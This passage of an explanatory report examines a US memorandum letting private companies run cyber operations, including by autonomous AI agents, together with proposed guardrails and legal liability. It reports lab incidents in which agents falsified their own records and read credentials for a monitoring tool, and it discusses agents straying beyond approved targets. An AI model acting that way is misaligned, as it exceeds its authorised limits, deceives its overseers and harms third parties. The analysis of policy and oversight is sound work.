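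The memorandum relies on staged approval and control of targets. One official from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security must review every operation and approve it in writing before the company acts. *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, compares this with the process the government set up in 2018 for offensive operations. The officials may not approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to amount to a use of force under international law. Federal agencies must also coordinate their plans, which gives another agency a chance to object to a badly chosen target.

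A company that discovers it has exceeded the approved limits must stop, follow procedures to minimise the intrusion's effects on those concerned, and notify the government immediately. This rule is sensible for human hackers, who usually know what they have done, but a company whose agent sends one message a day may discover very little. The memorandum's examples of unintended targets are all American people or systems, so a company might well build its first alarms around American addresses, even though an attack on a Polish hospital could also exceed the approved limits.

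An agent could also keep to its target list and still start a confrontation with a foreign government. The White House tells officials to assume that a foreign group is not part of a government unless clear intelligence shows that it is. If that assumption is wrong about a group on the list, the agent would be attacking a government's hackers while following its instructions.

The officials had until 11 October to write detailed procedures. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, which the Washington think tank CSIS published a week after the memorandum, says the missing details will determine whether the effort works.

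The Just Security article, whose author works with the people behind the IAPS report, proposes eight guardrails for any AI operations in the programme. Before an operation, the government would test the system on realistic, secure ranges and restrict the targets. Senior officials would certify that the system is fit for use, political leaders would decide whether its use is appropriate, and Congress would hear about both decisions. During the operation, staff would monitor the agent in real time, be able to constrain or shut it down, and keep logs that nobody can alter. The other two are heavier penalties for careless companies and stricter reporting when an agent exceeds its limits.

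The laboratory incidents support most of this. OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own records and read credentials for a monitoring tool, so the logs do need protection. Real-time monitoring is harder to reconcile with secrecy, and the article doesn't explain how it would work for an agent that is out of contact. The programme could avoid this problem by accepting only agents whose model runs on servers that the company or the government controls, though that would make the agents somewhat less stealthy. Outsiders might benefit most from the reporting rule, because Congress, and perhaps the public, would learn how often agents stray in live operations.

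### Who answers for a stray agent

A state is generally responsible for what its forces do in an official role, even when they exceed their orders, so it can't easily disown a military agent that hits a bystander abroad. Ee and colleagues add that a state must take reasonable measures to prevent activities within its jurisdiction from seriously harming other states, a duty that could cover an agent run by a private company. In an armed conflict, the state must also distinguish military targets from civilian ones. An agent that its operators are likely to lose control of might break that rule no matter how well they word its instructions.

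If the operators could not have foreseen the damage, they may have met their duty to take reasonable measures, and the victim then has no remedy under that duty. Ee and colleagues suggest that states consider strict liability for high-risk operations, which would make the state responsible however careful it had been.

The victim also has to prove who sent the agent. This may get harder because attackers can spread an operation across several models and companies. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect that no single observer would then have enough data to recognise it. Even with proof, international law offers few ways to hold a powerful state accountable.

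Companies mostly answer under national law instead. In the United States the main statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits access to a computer without authorisation. A prosecutor has to prove that somebody acted knowingly or intentionally, and an agent's own "intent" doesn't obviously count. In Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), lawyers at the firm consider how this might work:

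| What the user did | Likely question for a criminal court |
|---|---|
| Told the agent to hack | Little dispute, because the agent is a tool |
| Gave a capable agent broad or vague instructions | Was the break-in foreseeable enough to count as the user's knowing act? |
| Set limits, which the agent broke in a way nobody expected | Can anyone prove intent at all? |

As of 30 July 2026 there were no criminal cases about agents that hack on their own. Each published incident weakens the defence that nobody expected an agent to do this. Alston & Bird note that ignored warnings or disabled safety controls could count against a company, and that courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Laboratories regularly switch off safeguards for capability tests, so a court might have to decide whether doing so is reasonable testing or evidence of recklessness.

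Authorisation can also be disputed. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a civil case, customers gave Perplexity's AI browser their Amazon logins so that it could shop for them, and Amazon objected. The court found that Amazon was likely to succeed on some of its claims, because the customers' consent might not be enough once Amazon had expressly withdrawn its own. The order against Perplexity is on hold while it appeals. The same reasoning would matter to the garden centres' tester, who can't authorise an agent to enter the delivery company's system just because the client has a password for it. California has also passed a law that stops defendants in civil cases from escaping liability solely because the AI acted autonomously.

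Companies in the new US programme would rely on an exception in the computer-misuse statute for authorised law enforcement and intelligence work. No court has squarely decided whether the exception protects private firms, according to *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* (Cooper and Chertoff, 2026). Cooper and Chertoff also cite a recent Supreme Court decision, *Fluor v. Hencely*, under which contractors can't claim the government's immunity for conduct the government did not specifically order or authorise. In their view, an agent that bypasses its limits is by definition outside government supervision. The memorandum doesn't address lawsuits by third parties or the laws of the target's country.

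A company could therefore lose much of its legal protection when its agent strays. It would have to report the straying once it found out, and the government may require a bond of at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it breaks its contract. This gives careful companies a strong reason to watch their agents, but it also gives less careful ones a reason not to look too closely, which a court might treat as deliberate ignorance.
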